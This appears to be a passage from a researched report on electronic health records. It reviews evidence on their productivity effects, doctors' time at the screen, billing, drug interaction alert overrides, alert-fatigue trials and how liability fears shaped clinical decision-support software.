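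The economist Leila Agha (2014) used this approach on Medicare claims for 2.5 million admissions to about 3,900 hospitals between 1998 and 2005. Billed charges were 1.3 per cent higher after adoption, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = .056), and she found no savings even five years later. Spending on patients in the year after admission had been flat before adoption. Bronsoler and colleagues report that it then grew for four years and ended 4 per cent higher. Deaths and readmissions did not change on average. These results are roughly what one would expect if the software improved hospitals' billing and little else.

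Agha's data end four years before the HITECH Act, and later or narrower studies are kinder to the software. Bronsoler and colleagues describe several:

- Lin and colleagues (2018) examined Medicare claims from 2008 to 2013 and found that hospitals which added features to their records had fewer deaths within 30 days, but only after some years.
- McCullough and colleagues (2016) found benefits for pneumonia and heart failure among the sickest 30 to 40 per cent of patients. An average over all patients, like Agha's, could hide an effect of this kind.
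- Miller and Tucker (2011) studied American births from 1995 to 2006. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in adoption reduced deaths among newborns by 3 per cent.
- Dranove and colleagues (2014) found that hospitals' operating costs rose sharply just after adoption and then began to fall.

Miller and Tucker used differences in state privacy laws to estimate how electronic records affected deaths among babies. Some states had passed strict laws, which made the records less useful and slowed their adoption. These laws have no obvious connection with how well a hospital looks after babies, so a difference in deaths between states with and without them is more likely to come from the records. This comparison gave a larger but less precise estimate than the original one.

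The medical literature is more favourable to electronic records than the economic literature, though it relies more on simple comparisons between hospitals. Bronsoler and colleagues say that in a large 2011 review, 60 per cent of the studies found significant benefits, 30 per cent found no significant effect and 10 per cent found harm. The Bipartisan Policy Center cited a figure of 92 per cent favourable results from a 2011 review, apparently the same one, and wrote in the heading that the evidence "overwhelmingly" showed that records save money. The higher figure probably counts mixed results as favourable, and many of the studies concerned quality or satisfaction rather than money.

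Gains in output have been small. Lee, McCullough and Town studied 309 Californian hospitals from 1998 to 2007 for *The Impact of Health Information Technology on Hospital Productivity*. They measured output as value added, which is revenue minus the cost of supplies and other purchases. An extra dollar of information technology brought a high return. Hospitals more than tripled their use of the technology, but it accounted for only about 6 per cent of their growth in output.

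### Where doctors' time went

If the software had saved doctors time, studies of their working day should show it. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Christine Sinsky, a physician at the American Medical Association, and her colleagues had observers follow 57 doctors in four specialties for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27 per cent of the office day face to face with patients and 49 per cent on electronic records and desk work, according to the AHA's *Physicians spend nearly twice as much time on EHR/desk work as patients*. Only 21 of the doctors kept a diary of their work at night, and they reported one or two hours of it.

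*Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2017) used software logs as well as observation to study 142 family doctors in Wisconsin. The doctors spent nearly six hours of a typical 11.4-hour working day in the electronic record, according to AONL (2017), an association of nurse leaders.

Neither study had a comparison from the days of paper records, when doctors also had plenty of desk work. Evidence from that time is mostly anecdotal. *AI in the Health Care Sector* (Baily and Kane, 2025) quotes Nirav Shah, a Stanford doctor, who said that admitting a patient used to take him 45 minutes and now takes an hour and 45 minutes. His memory of one task cannot show how much time doctors lost overall. The time studies are better evidence that the promised savings did not occur than that paper was faster.

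Researchers now usually report how many hours a doctor actively uses the record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. This includes use on evenings and days off, so a figure of six does not mean that a doctor spends six of her eight clinic hours at the screen. The largest study, *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024), covers 200,081 doctors who used Epic's software. Their figure was 5.8 hours, with 3.4 during clinic hours, 1.2 before or after clinic, and 1.3 on days without appointments. Writing notes took 2.3 hours, reading charts 1.1, and orders and messages 0.8 each. Timing stops after five seconds without a click or keystroke, so the true figure is probably higher.

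Two other studies use the same measure. *More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024) followed a group of Wisconsin doctors for four years. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) studied AI scribes at five academic centres and recorded how long clinicians spent in the electronic record before the scribes were introduced.

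| Study | Period | Clinicians | Hours in the record per 8 hours of appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arndt, Micek and colleagues | 2019–20 | 141 primary care doctors | 6.0 |
| Arndt, Micek and colleagues | 2022–23 | The same 141 doctors | 6.5 |
| Holmgren and colleagues | 2021–22 | 200,081 doctors | 5.8 (primary care 7.3) |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 2023–25, before AI scribes | 8,581 clinicians | 7.4 for later users of scribes, 7.0 for others |

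The figures from the academic centres are the newest, but clinicians there may differ from other doctors, so the figures do not show that the national average has risen to seven hours. The Wisconsin study is the best evidence of a trend because it followed the same people. The time they spent in the record rose by 28 minutes, even though they saw slightly fewer patients per session.

Because of this work, a typical doctor with 33.2 hours of scheduled appointments has a 40-hour week, according to the AMA's *In 1st physician job, how much of your week will be spent on the EHR?*. Seeing fewer patients does not reduce time in the record proportionately. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* (2026) followed 772 doctors who had cut back their visits. A year later, their visits had fallen by 32.6 per cent relative to other doctors', but their time in the record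 had fallen by only 21.2 per cent.

### Notes written for billing

Kellermann and Jones thought that many suppliers designed their software mainly to support documentation and billing. Insurers pay more for complex cases, and to get the higher payment a doctor has to record the history, symptoms and examinations that justify it. Doctors also spend more of their time in the record on notes than on any other task. But the time studies do not separate the text a bill requires from the text the next doctor needs, so the evidence on this explanation comes from the bills.

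Ganju and colleagues (2021) studied hospitals in four states from 2004 to 2013. After hospitals introduced computerised order entry, they recorded their patients as sicker, but only if they were not subject to a Medicare programme that audits for inflated bills. If the software had only made records more accurate, audited hospitals should have recorded sicker patients too. This is good evidence that some hospitals used the software to exaggerate how sick their patients were.

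Two other studies found no such effect. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2014) compared hospitals that adopted electronic records with others and found no significant difference in severity or Medicare spending, though they had only four years of data. Lee and Choi (2021), in *Improved efficiency of coding systems with health information technology*, followed 309 Californian hospitals from 2009 to 2015. They found that more technology was associated with a lower case-mix index, a measure of how complex a hospital's cases are, whereas exaggeration would raise the index.

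Billing probably explains part of why spending did not fall, and it gives hospitals a reason to want long notes. It cannot explain why doctors' time in the record has kept growing. In Wisconsin, time spent on notes rose by less than three minutes between 2019 and 2023, while orders took 23 minutes more and messages 14 minutes more. (Time on other tasks in the record fell.)

### Clerical work that moved to doctors

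When doctors enter orders on screen, they save the pharmacy time but spend more of their own on work that a clerk might once have done. Bronsoler and colleagues found that medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictated notes, did worse in employment and wages as electronic records spread. Doctors now often have to produce the notes themselves.

The most direct test comes from Bhargava and Mishra (2014), who followed 87 doctors at 12 clinics as electronic records were installed. They predicted that productivity would rise for doctors who mostly look up information and fall for those who mostly enter it. After the initial disruption, specialists in internal medicine produced 1 per cent more billed work (in wRVUs), paediatricians 2 per cent less and family doctors 5 per cent less. The sample is small, but the results matched the prediction, and a national average would have hidden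 the differences between specialties.

Sinsky's hypothesis is that the same process explains why some specialties spend much less time in the record. Primary care doctors average 7.3 hours in the record per eight hours of appointments, and orthopaedic surgeons average 3.3. In the AMA's *Five physician specialties that spend the most time in the EHR*, she suggested that many of the specialties that perform procedures have hired staff to help with orders and notes and to answer messages first. The difference may also come from the work itself. A family doctor managing an elderly patient's diabetes, blood pressure and depression has more to read and write than a surgeon repairing a knee, even if staff do the typing for both. Comparing doctors in the same specialty with and without such staff would help show how much of the difference is due to staffing.

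### Records that do not travel

In 2017, 96 per cent of American general hospitals had a certified record system. Yet *Do Market Characteristics Matter?*, a study of information exchange, reports that 32 per cent of patients who had seen a provider in the past year had to repeat a procedure, give their history again or bring a test result themselves because earlier data were missing.

Suppliers and hospitals both had reasons not to make records easier to share. Three suppliers (Epic, Meditech and Cerner) held more than 65 per cent of the market, and a hospital whose records work badly with other systems will find it harder to switch supplier. Hospitals can also keep patients by making it awkward to take their records elsewhere. Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016 partly to stop suppliers from blocking the exchange of records.

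Menachemi and colleagues (2018) reviewed 24 articles and found that better exchange of records tended to cut costs by reducing duplicate procedures and scans. But easy access to results can also encourage testing. *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* cites a study in which doctors with electronic access to laboratory and imaging results may have ordered 40 to 70 per cent more tests.

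Britain's National Health Service has a single public payer and does not pay doctors for each service, which should have made records easier to connect. But it spent $16 billion in the 2000s on a national system that failed. Fragmentation and fee-for-service payment may have made the American problem worse, but removing them would not have been enough to solve it.

### Gains that productivity figures miss

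Some benefits of electronic records do not count as output. If Miller and Tucker are right, the records saved newborn babies, but neither value added nor wRVUs would reflect that. Patients can also read their results at home and write to their doctors. Healthcare Dive reported that patients sent an average of 2.5 messages each in 2025, up from 0.99 in 2020. It also noted research linking patient portal use to greater satisfaction and more reliable use of medicines.

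Messages help explain why patients can gain while doctors feel less productive. If a written answer saves a patient a trip, the clinic records one fewer visit and the doctor has one more task in her inbox. But messages may be adding to older forms of contact more than replacing them. epocrates' *EHR workload surge persists post COVID-19* (2025) reports that telephone calls did not fall nationally as messages increased. In Wisconsin, calls fell by about three per eight hours of appointments, while patients' requests for advice rose by about five.

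Counting visits can also make worse care look productive. *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity* (Li, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 218,610 doctors and found that those who spent less than 3.2 minutes per visit reviewing the chart were more likely to have many visits. The logs don't show whether these doctors read efficiently or skipped things that mattered.

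Unmeasured benefits are a good reason not to call the subsidy a failure. They do little to support RAND's forecast, though, because most of the forecast $81 billion was supposed to come from using fewer resources.

### Organisations that changed the work

Some providers did gain from electronic records. Hitt and Tambe (2016) studied 304 nursing homes in New York State and found that productivity rose by about 1 per cent after they adopted the records. In homes that scored well above average for letting staff collaborate, make decisions and solve problems, the gain was larger by 1.5 per cent or more. Early adopters may already have been improving, but that would not easily explain why the gain depended on how homes organised their staff.

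Local expertise also seems to matter. *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* cites research in which adopting electronic records raised costs, especially in areas with little information technology. At Kaiser Permanente, a large health system with its own insurance and hospitals, managers negotiated the change with staff, found other jobs for people from the paper chart rooms, and improved patients' satisfaction.

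A simple schedule change can reduce doctors' after-hours work. A large network of clinics in the western United States had been scheduling doctors as if work in the electronic record took no time, then reserved one appointment slot in each half-day for it. Medical Economics reported that doctors' evening and weekend work dropped quickly, while their productivity dipped modestly and then stabilised. Reserving a slot moves the record work into the working day but does not reduce the amount of it.

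Brynjolfsson and Wachter explain the lag as another case of the productivity paradox, worsened by features of health care that make new technology harder to introduce than in other industries. They think culture, leadership, workforce and workflow need to change. Their account fits the results from the nursing homes and the studies in which costs fell and survival improved only some years after adoption.

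Gradual learning explains the evidence on doctors' time less well. If hospitals were learning to use the software, the hours that doctors spend in it should by now be falling. The Wisconsin doctors worked in an established system with an experienced supplier, yet their hours rose. The pandemic accounts for some of the increase in messages, but orders took longer every year of the study. Hospitals plausibly did learn, but mostly how to do what earned them money. A health system earns more from complete bills and full schedules, while the doctor bears much of the burden of an extra hour in the evening.

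The same disagreement affects forecasts for AI. Brynjolfsson and Wachter hope for a shorter delay, partly because they think many health organisations are now better prepared to make such changes. Baily and Kane discuss an estimate by the economist David Cutler and consultants at McKinsey that AI could raise productivity in American health care by 5 to 10 per cent within five years, a gain worth $200 billion to $360 billion. They think gains of that size are possible but doubt they will come that soon, because clinical practice is very hard to change where providers control how they work. They argue that strong financial incentives might speed up change, but that the present system does not provide them.

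## Drug interaction alerts and why doctors override them

To collect the federal subsidy, hospitals had to turn on drug interaction alerts, which warn a doctor that two of a patient's drugs may be dangerous together. Doctors override most of these alerts. They are often right to, because many alerts warn of an unlikely danger or one the doctor has already dealt with. But some patients have been harmed after an override.

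Interaction alerts had weaker evidence behind them than some other kinds of decision support, such as adjusting doses for patients with poor kidney function, according to *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019). But interaction alerts were easy to supply because hospitals could buy the rules ready-made.

### How the software produces an alert

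Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, develops a urinary infection. Her doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, so she could bleed.

Her hospital has bought a commercial database, called a knowledge base, that lists pairs of interacting drugs and grades each by severity. When the doctor orders the antibiotic, the software checks it against every drug on the woman's list. If it finds a pair graded above the hospital's threshold, it interrupts the doctor with an alert. Many hospitals ask doctors who override an alert to pick a reason from a list. Hard stops, which a doctor cannot override, are rare even for severe interactions.

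A rule like this uses little more than the names of the two drugs. The woman's risk also depends on the dose of the antibiotic, how many days she takes it, and her latest INR, a blood test that shows how slowly her blood clots. A doctor who plans to lower the warfarin dose and repeat the test often can reasonably prescribe both drugs, but gets the same alert as a doctor who has forgotten about the warfarin.

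*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a 2022 evaluation at a large teaching hospital, traced false alarms to two faults. The software looked for interacting drugs over too long a period, and it ignored patients' measurements, such as electrocardiograms that show whether a drug is disturbing the heart's rhythm. Nearly half of the hospital's "very severe" alerts came from a single combination, a newer anticoagulant tablet with an injected heparin. Doctors often switch patients from one to the other, so many of these alerts probably concerned a drug the patient had just stopped taking.

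The choice of database also matters. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department that replaced one commercial database with another. The new one was cheaper, covered fewer drugs and lacked two types of alert. Doctors kept prescribing much the same range of drugs, but they saw more alerts and overrode a larger share of them.

Allergy alerts work similarly and have similar faults. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined 101,492 alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama. The doctor had ordered the exact drug on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7 per cent of cases, and the rest involved related drugs. In 70 per cent of cases, the patient had taken the ordered drug before, usually after the allergy was recorded.

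### How often doctors override interaction alerts

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8 per cent of interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. Looking at what each study counted is more useful.

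*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) examined four days of orders by 461 doctors. Wright and colleagues gathered a year of interaction alerts from ten American organisations. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined only alerts for the more dangerous combinations, at an academic centre with a new commercial record system. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied primary care practices whose alerts had already been screened to remove unimportant ones.

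| Study | Alerts counted | Number of alerts | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | Screened interaction alerts in primary care, 2009–11 | 24,849 | 60% |
| Bryant and colleagues | Interaction and allergy alerts in a teaching hospital system, four days | 2,455 | 95.1% of interaction alerts |
| Wright and colleagues | All interaction alerts at ten sites, 2016 | 3.1 million | 91% (65% to 95% by site) |
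| Edrees and colleagues | High-priority interaction alerts, 2016–17 | 16,011 | 95.7% |
| *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* | "Very severe" interaction alerts, 2019–21 | 38,409 | 88.2% |

One of Wright's sites supplied almost half of the 3.1 million alerts, but leaving it out lowers the override rate only to 90 per cent. Doctors overrode "high-priority" and "very severe" alerts about as often as interaction alerts in general. The override rate was lowest in the primary care practices that had removed weak alerts beforehand. This is consistent with doctors responding to better alerts, although primary care differs from hospital work in other ways.

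The hospitals in Bryant's study had also tried hard to improve their alerts, but their doctors still overrode them as often as doctors had a decade earlier. Senior doctors and trainees overrode alerts at about the same rate.

### How many of the overrides were mistakes

To find out how many overrides were mistakes, researchers have to read patients' charts and decide whether each one made sense.

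Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2 per cent appropriate. The inappropriate ones put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage, and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerves. Because the study covered only the heaviest overriders, the share of appropriate overrides may be higher among their colleagues.

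About 68 per cent of the overrides at the hospital Edrees and colleagues studied were appropriate, if each group of alerts is weighted by its share of all overrides. That is very close to the result from primary care. The rate in their sample was only 45.4 per cent because the sample overrepresented the most severe alerts. They reviewed all 193 overrides of those alerts and 371 of the 15,125 others, so the most severe alerts made up a third of the sample but about 1 per cent of all overrides. Reviewers judged 68.7 per cent of the other overrides appropriate, and almost none of the severe ones.

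The 193 severe cases are still alarming. They involved drug pairs for which the hospital had earlier used hard stops. The new system let doctors override the alerts, and they did so 87 per cent of the time. Reviewers thought only one of the 193 overrides was appropriate. The method may partly explain this, since the reviewers applied criteria fixed in advance to combinations that the hospital had already decided nobody should prescribe. But even a generous reviewer would probably have objected to many of the overrides.

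Edrees and colleagues also looked for harm and found 5.1 drug injuries per 100 overrides. Among patients who received the drug, 9.4 per cent had an injury after an inappropriate override, about twice the 4.3 per cent after an appropriate one. But the reviewers found no injury in about nine out of ten of the inappropriate cases, so a doctor who wrongly dismisses a warning will usually see nothing bad happen and will not learn from experience that she was wrong. The study did not compare these patients with others whose doctors accepted the alert, so it cannot show how many of the injuries accepting the alert would have prevented.

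Other reviewers have reached very different figures. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overridden alerts that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent across studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar range. Alerts vary between hospitals, as do reviewers' standards. Only five of O'Sullivan's 44 studies measured what happened to patients.

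Pharmacists at the teaching hospital in the 2022 evaluation checked overrides of "very severe" alerts and recommended a change in 3.2 per cent of them. Doctors accepted about four-fifths of the recommendations, so roughly one in 40 checked overrides led to a different prescription.

### What doctors give as their reasons

The reasons doctors select when they override an alert are not very reliable evidence, though they may take less work to gather than chart reviews. Wright and colleagues found 177 different reasons across their ten sites, with three offered at one site and 100 at another. Seven sites included reasons that made no sense for a drug interaction, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because the software used one list for every kind of alert. Doctors chose these senseless reasons almost 85,000 times. When a hospital requires a typed explanation, some doctors enter a space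 or random letters to get past the screen.

The most common reason doctors selected, at about 40 per cent of all those recorded, was that they would monitor the patient or take precautions. "Not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk" came next. Promising to monitor the woman on warfarin could be an excellent response, but only if somebody then orders the blood test. Only one of the ten sites let doctors order such precautions from the alert itself, and only for a few interactions. Elsewhere, doctors had to close the alert, finish the prescription and remember to order the test separately. Some doctors also chose "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician", although the software did not necessarily notify that person.

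### Too many alerts, or too few useful ones

Hospitals often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but the term covers more than one problem. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. One was cognitive overload, in which a clinician has too much work and too many uninformative alerts to pick out the ones that matter. The other was desensitisation, in which a clinician stops responding to an alert after seeing it many times.

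The records supported overload as an explanation more than desensitisation. Clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, especially when the alerts repeated earlier ones for the same patient. Their response to a new alert did not decline over time. A repeated alert rarely tells a clinician anything new, so this result suggests removing repeats before addressing the total number of alerts.

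Bryant and colleagues doubted that fatigue caused the overrides. The doctors they studied saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day, and those who saw more did not override a noticeably larger share. But the data covered only four days, too short a period to show habits formed over years, and the count left out every other kind of interruption. The study is good evidence that doctors do not always pay attention to alerts, even when they see few of them.

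Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) complained that some alerts were useless and that others they wanted did not exist. One wanted a single notice when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spent so much time wondering whether they were. Clinicians tended to quickly dismiss alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another reason. One participant felt no fatigue from the existing alerts because they were so poor that staff did not rely on them.

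Ray and colleagues suggest a way to tell alert fatigue from bad alert design. Clinicians who override every type of alert at about the same high rate may have stopped reading the alerts. If they override some types much more than others, they are distinguishing between alerts, and poorly designed ones may be misleading them.

The allergy alerts in Alabama fit the first pattern. Doctors overrode 98.9 per cent of alerts about milder reactions and 98.5 per cent of those about potentially life-threatening ones. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues that they often knew when a false alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss it. But the rates alone do not prove fatigue. If nearly all the alerts about life-threatening reactions were false too, doctors who read each one in full would still have overridden nearly all of them.

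Ray and colleagues propose a stricter measure, a lasting fall in appropriate responses. It could help settle the matter, but it still needs testing and the data for it are scarce. Only three of the 22 reviews they examined reported whether overrides were appropriate. The only review with a working definition of alert fatigue used the number of alerts, so a doctor who gets few alerts would not count as fatigued even if she ignores every one.

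### A stronger alert in Philadelphia

If doctors dismiss alerts too easily, hospitals could make them harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and his colleagues tried this in two randomised trials of warfarin alerts in Philadelphia.

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested alerts about prescribing warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers, a combination that can cause bleeding. Some clinicians received a custom alert that required a response, and the others received the supplier's standard alert, which did not. The custom alert was no better at preventing the combination.

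The other trial tested a much stronger alert for the drug pair in the example above, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. It began in August 2006 and included nearly 2,000 clinicians at two academic hospitals. The researchers called their alert a "nearly hard stop" because a doctor who still wanted both drugs had to take extra steps, usually calling the pharmacy. They counted a response as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were successful for 57.2 per cent of the nearly hard stops, compared with 13.5 per cent of alerts under the usual arrangement.

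According to Penn Medicine, the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because the alert had delayed needed treatment for four patients. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. A safety measure had also delayed urgent drugs in Pittsburgh.

The trial's measure of success could not have revealed this problem, because it counted every dropped order as a success, even when the patient needed the drug. The trial also had too few patients to show whether the alert did more harm than good. The alert fired 194 times, and doctors dropped about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate. If one in 20 of those orders would have led to serious bleeding, the alert prevented about as many injuries as it caused delays. A review board has good reason to stop a trial that has caused definite delays when its benefits are only possible.

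Together, the trial and the study of severe alerts by Edrees and colleagues show how hard it is to choose the right strength for an alert. Doctors nearly always overrode warnings about the worst combinations when they could, but some patients waited for drugs they needed when Strom's team made overriding difficult. A near-hard stop suits combinations that almost no patient should receive. Warfarin with this antibiotic is not one of them, because a doctor can manage the risk with a lower dose and more blood tests.

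### Kidney alerts at six hospitals

Other alerts are designed to catch problems that doctors may have missed. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects about 15 per cent of hospital patients and causes no symptoms of its own. Doctors record fewer than half of the cases. Many hospitals in the United States and Britain adopted automatic warnings for the condition before there was good evidence that they helped patients.

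*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested such a warning on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software looked for a rise in creatinine, the waste product that triggered the gentamicin alert in the first example. When it found one, it randomly assigned the patient to alerts or usual care. In the alert group, a window opened whenever a clinician who could write orders looked at the patient's record. The window offered a set of tests but did not identify which of the patient's drugs might be harming the kidneys.

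The alerts changed what clinicians did, but only slightly. For example, 38.4 per cent of patients with alerts had an order for an intravenous drip within a day, compared with 34.8 per cent of the usual-care group. Patients did not benefit. Within 14 days, 21.3 per cent of the alert group and 20.9 per cent of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed a worse kidney injury. The death rate was 8.9 per cent in both groups.

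At the two hospitals without teaching programmes, however, 15.6 per cent of patients with alerts died (59 deaths), compared with 8.6 per cent of those without (33 deaths). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients with alerts died than patients without, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

It is hard to know how seriously to take the extra deaths. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (P = .003), and the death rate without alerts matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier. Before switching on the alerts at these two hospitals, the researchers had also planned to compare hospitals. But they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and six hospitals can be grouped in many ways. They looked for explanations, including excess fluids, harmful drugs and the number of other alerts, but none accounted for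 the deaths. Wilson and colleagues treated the finding as a hypothesis for further research.

The trial went ahead without patients' consent on the assumption that an informational alert carries minimal risk. The alerts may have done no harm, but Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption was wrong. They suggested that an alert might distract clinicians from more important care or push them to act when waiting would be better.

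Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues gave clinicians something more specific to do in their next trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*. The trial had more than 5,000 participants, and its alerts were for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reported that clinicians stopped significantly more of these drugs and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. The subgroup benefit calls for as much caution as the extra deaths at two hospitals. The change in prescribing is firmer evidence that an alert works better when it identifies a problem the doctor can fix.

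*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with a total of 41,837 patients. Patients with alerts were no less likely to die, but their kidney injuries were less likely to get worse. These patients also saw kidney specialists more often, took fewer anti-inflammatory drugs and received more dialysis. More dialysis might mean that doctors caught serious cases earlier or that they treated people who would have recovered without it.

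### What decision support achieves on average

These disappointing trials are not typical of decision support as a whole. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials covering 1.2 million patients. The programs tested had many different uses, such as reminding doctors about vaccines, suggesting tests and warning about drugs.

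On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In a typical control group, about 39 per cent of patients received that care, so the software would raise the figure to about 45 per cent, and more than half would still go without it. The gain for prescribing was 4.4 points. A gain of this size in vaccination is well worth having across a whole population.

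Patients' health changed much less. Thirty trials reported results such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure or avoided bleeding, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. A quarter of the trials had changes below −0.7 points and a quarter had changes above 1.9. Many of these trials were probably too short or too small to detect rare injuries, so better care may still have made a difference. But a hospital cannot assume that patients benefit just because doctors are following more recommendations.

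Results also varied widely around the average. Care improved by more than 10 points in a quarter of the trials, and by 62 in one. Kwan and colleagues looked for what the most successful programs had in common. Gains were larger in trials with children and in trials where few patients had received the recommended care beforehand, but these features explained little of the variation. A hospital that buys decision support today may see a large effect, but nobody can reliably predict whether it will.

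### Reducing alerts without losing the useful ones

Wright and colleagues recommend three changes to alerts. First, like PSNet, they would let only severe interactions interrupt the doctor, and would show minor ones quietly or not at all. Their example of a severe interaction is the antibiotic clarithromycin with the cholesterol drug simvastatin, a combination that can destroy muscle and damage the kidneys. A minor one is calcium with thyroid hormone, which the patient only needs to take at different times. Second, alerts should use relevant test results, so that a recent normal heart tracing could suppress a warning about heart rhythm. Third, doctors should be able to order a blood test or another precaution directly from the alert.

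The trials that Kwan and colleagues analysed give this last idea some support. Programs that let clinicians carry out the recommended action on the spot improved care by 4.4 points more than those that did not. Programs that required clinicians to give a reason for refusing advice also did better, by 4.8 points, which seems to conflict with Strom's result on painkillers. But Kwan's figures compare different programs in different trials, so other features may explain the gap. Strom's team tested the requirement directly, though only for one pair of drugs.

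Removing weaker alerts has had a limited effect on how doctors treat the rest. In *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Knight, Maygers and colleagues studied a Johns Hopkins hospital in Baltimore that turned off its intermediate-severity interaction alerts. Doctors saw far fewer alerts and accepted a larger share of those that remained, but they still overrode the great majority. Fewer interruptions are valuable in themselves, even if doctors do not pay much more attention to the remaining alerts.

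More selective changes could remove many alerts at little risk. At the teaching hospital where one anticoagulant combination caused half of the "very severe" alerts, a shorter search period for that pair might stop most of the false ones. Masud and colleagues estimated that an Alabama hospital could suppress between 52 and 70 per cent of its allergy alerts by checking whether the patient had taken the drug before, but they have not yet tested this in practice. An earlier dose makes a serious reaction less likely but does not rule it out, and the record of that dose does not always show how well the patient tolerated it.

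Hospitals that remove alerts should therefore keep counting drug injuries, but these are rare enough that it may take a single hospital years to tell whether they have increased. Doctors notice right away that they are interrupted less. If a patient is later injured, her lawyer may ask why the hospital turned off the warning. Fear of that question is one reason hospitals and suppliers keep alerts that almost everyone overrides.

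## How fear of lawsuits shaped alerts and now shapes clinical AI

Several lawyers and doctors have argued that suppliers and hospitals are slow to remove weak alerts because a missing warning can lead to a lawsuit, whereas nobody sues over useless ones. Fear of lawsuits does seem to have influenced the software, although lawsuits over missing alerts have been very rare. The same fear now affects clinical AI.

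### Who pays for one more warning

The argument comes mainly from two RAND researchers, who stated it briefly in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (Greenberg and Ridgely, 2011) and worked it out in detail in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012).

Fear of lawsuits first affects alerts when a supplier decides whether to include a rare drug interaction in its database. If the supplier leaves it out and a patient is harmed, the supplier may be sued, so its lawyers advise including it. The extra warning costs the supplier almost nothing, but doctors have to read it or click past it.

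Suppose the interaction seriously harms one in 100,000 patients who take both drugs, and a doctor needs five seconds to deal with each warning. Doctors would then spend about 139 hours for each patient they might protect. A health system could reasonably decide to use that time for something else. The supplier has no reason to make the calculation, because its own staff don't spend those hours. If the extra warnings cause a doctor to overlook a more important one, the supplier can reply that its software displayed the important one too.

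Hospitals could shorten the list themselves, but if their technicians have made even trivial changes to the software, the supplier may be able to blame the hospital for an injury. Some suppliers also wrote contracts that stopped hospitals from changing the severity levels of warnings. Doctors end up with more warnings than they can read, and the computer records each one they ignore. Greenberg and Ridgely called the result a "perverse equilibrium" that leaves patients, doctors and hospitals worse off.

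The suppliers' caution may not protect them from lawsuits. Ridgely and Greenberg pointed out that a patient's lawyer could call excessive warnings a product defect, because they make the useful ones worthless. They could not tell whether giving too many warnings or too few posed the greater legal risk.

### Contracts and the learned intermediary

American courts have long accepted that a drug company cannot know every patient who takes its product. The company meets its duty by warning the prescribing doctor, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary", and she decides whether the drug suits the patient. Software suppliers adopted the same reasoning. They said they did not practise medicine, so clinicians should notice when the software was wrong.

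Ross Koppel, who had studied order-entry errors in Philadelphia, and the software designer David Kreda objected to this in a 2009 article in JAMA. Penn Medicine summarised their examples of faults that a clinician might not notice. One program confused kilograms with pounds when calculating doses by weight. Another wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. A trauma team caught a program that miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls, but if they had missed the error, the hospital would have been responsible for the harm.

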